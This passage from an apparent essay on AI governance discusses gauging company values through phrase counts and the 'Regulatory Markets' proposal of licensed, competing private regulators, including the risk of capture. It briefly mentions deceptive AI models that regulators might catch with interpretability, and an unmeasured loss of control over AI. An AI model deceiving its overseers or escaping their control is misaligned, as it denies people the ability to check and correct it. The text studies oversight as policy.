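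An analyst can gather evidence by interviewing staff, if the company cooperates, or by counting telling phrases in company documents, such as "return on investment" or "fairness metrics". Phrase counts can easily be misleading, because a company that writes about fairness in every press release may ignore it when it hires raters. The method would work much better if companies had to disclose their rating guidelines and how they settle disagreements. Even then, an analyst could use it to explain why a company chose certain values, but not to tell whether its model had learned them.

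### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest a way to pay for better methods of checking AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, then license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find the best ways to reach those outcomes, and the government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

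If private regulators competed for business, officials would not have to design technical tests themselves, which would help governments that struggle to hire specialists. Alignment researchers would also gain a new kind of customer. A regulator would have a reason to fund interpretability research if it could win business by using interpretability to catch deceptive models faster and more cheaply than its rivals. At present, the main buyers of alignment methods are AI developers, who prefer methods that improve their products.

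The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one client could ruin a private regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them. The government could reduce the danger by assigning regulators to companies at random, or by retesting some of the models the regulators approve. Both would be stricter than the White House's current plan, under which developers choose their own auditors.

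Retesting requires technical staff and model access that governments often lack, so a regulatory market would reduce their need for expertise without removing it. The market also depends on outcomes that officials can measure. They can count fraud cases or failures of medical software and compare one regulator's clients with another's. They have no such record for a loss of control that has never happened, so a regulator that did nothing to prevent one could keep its licence for years.
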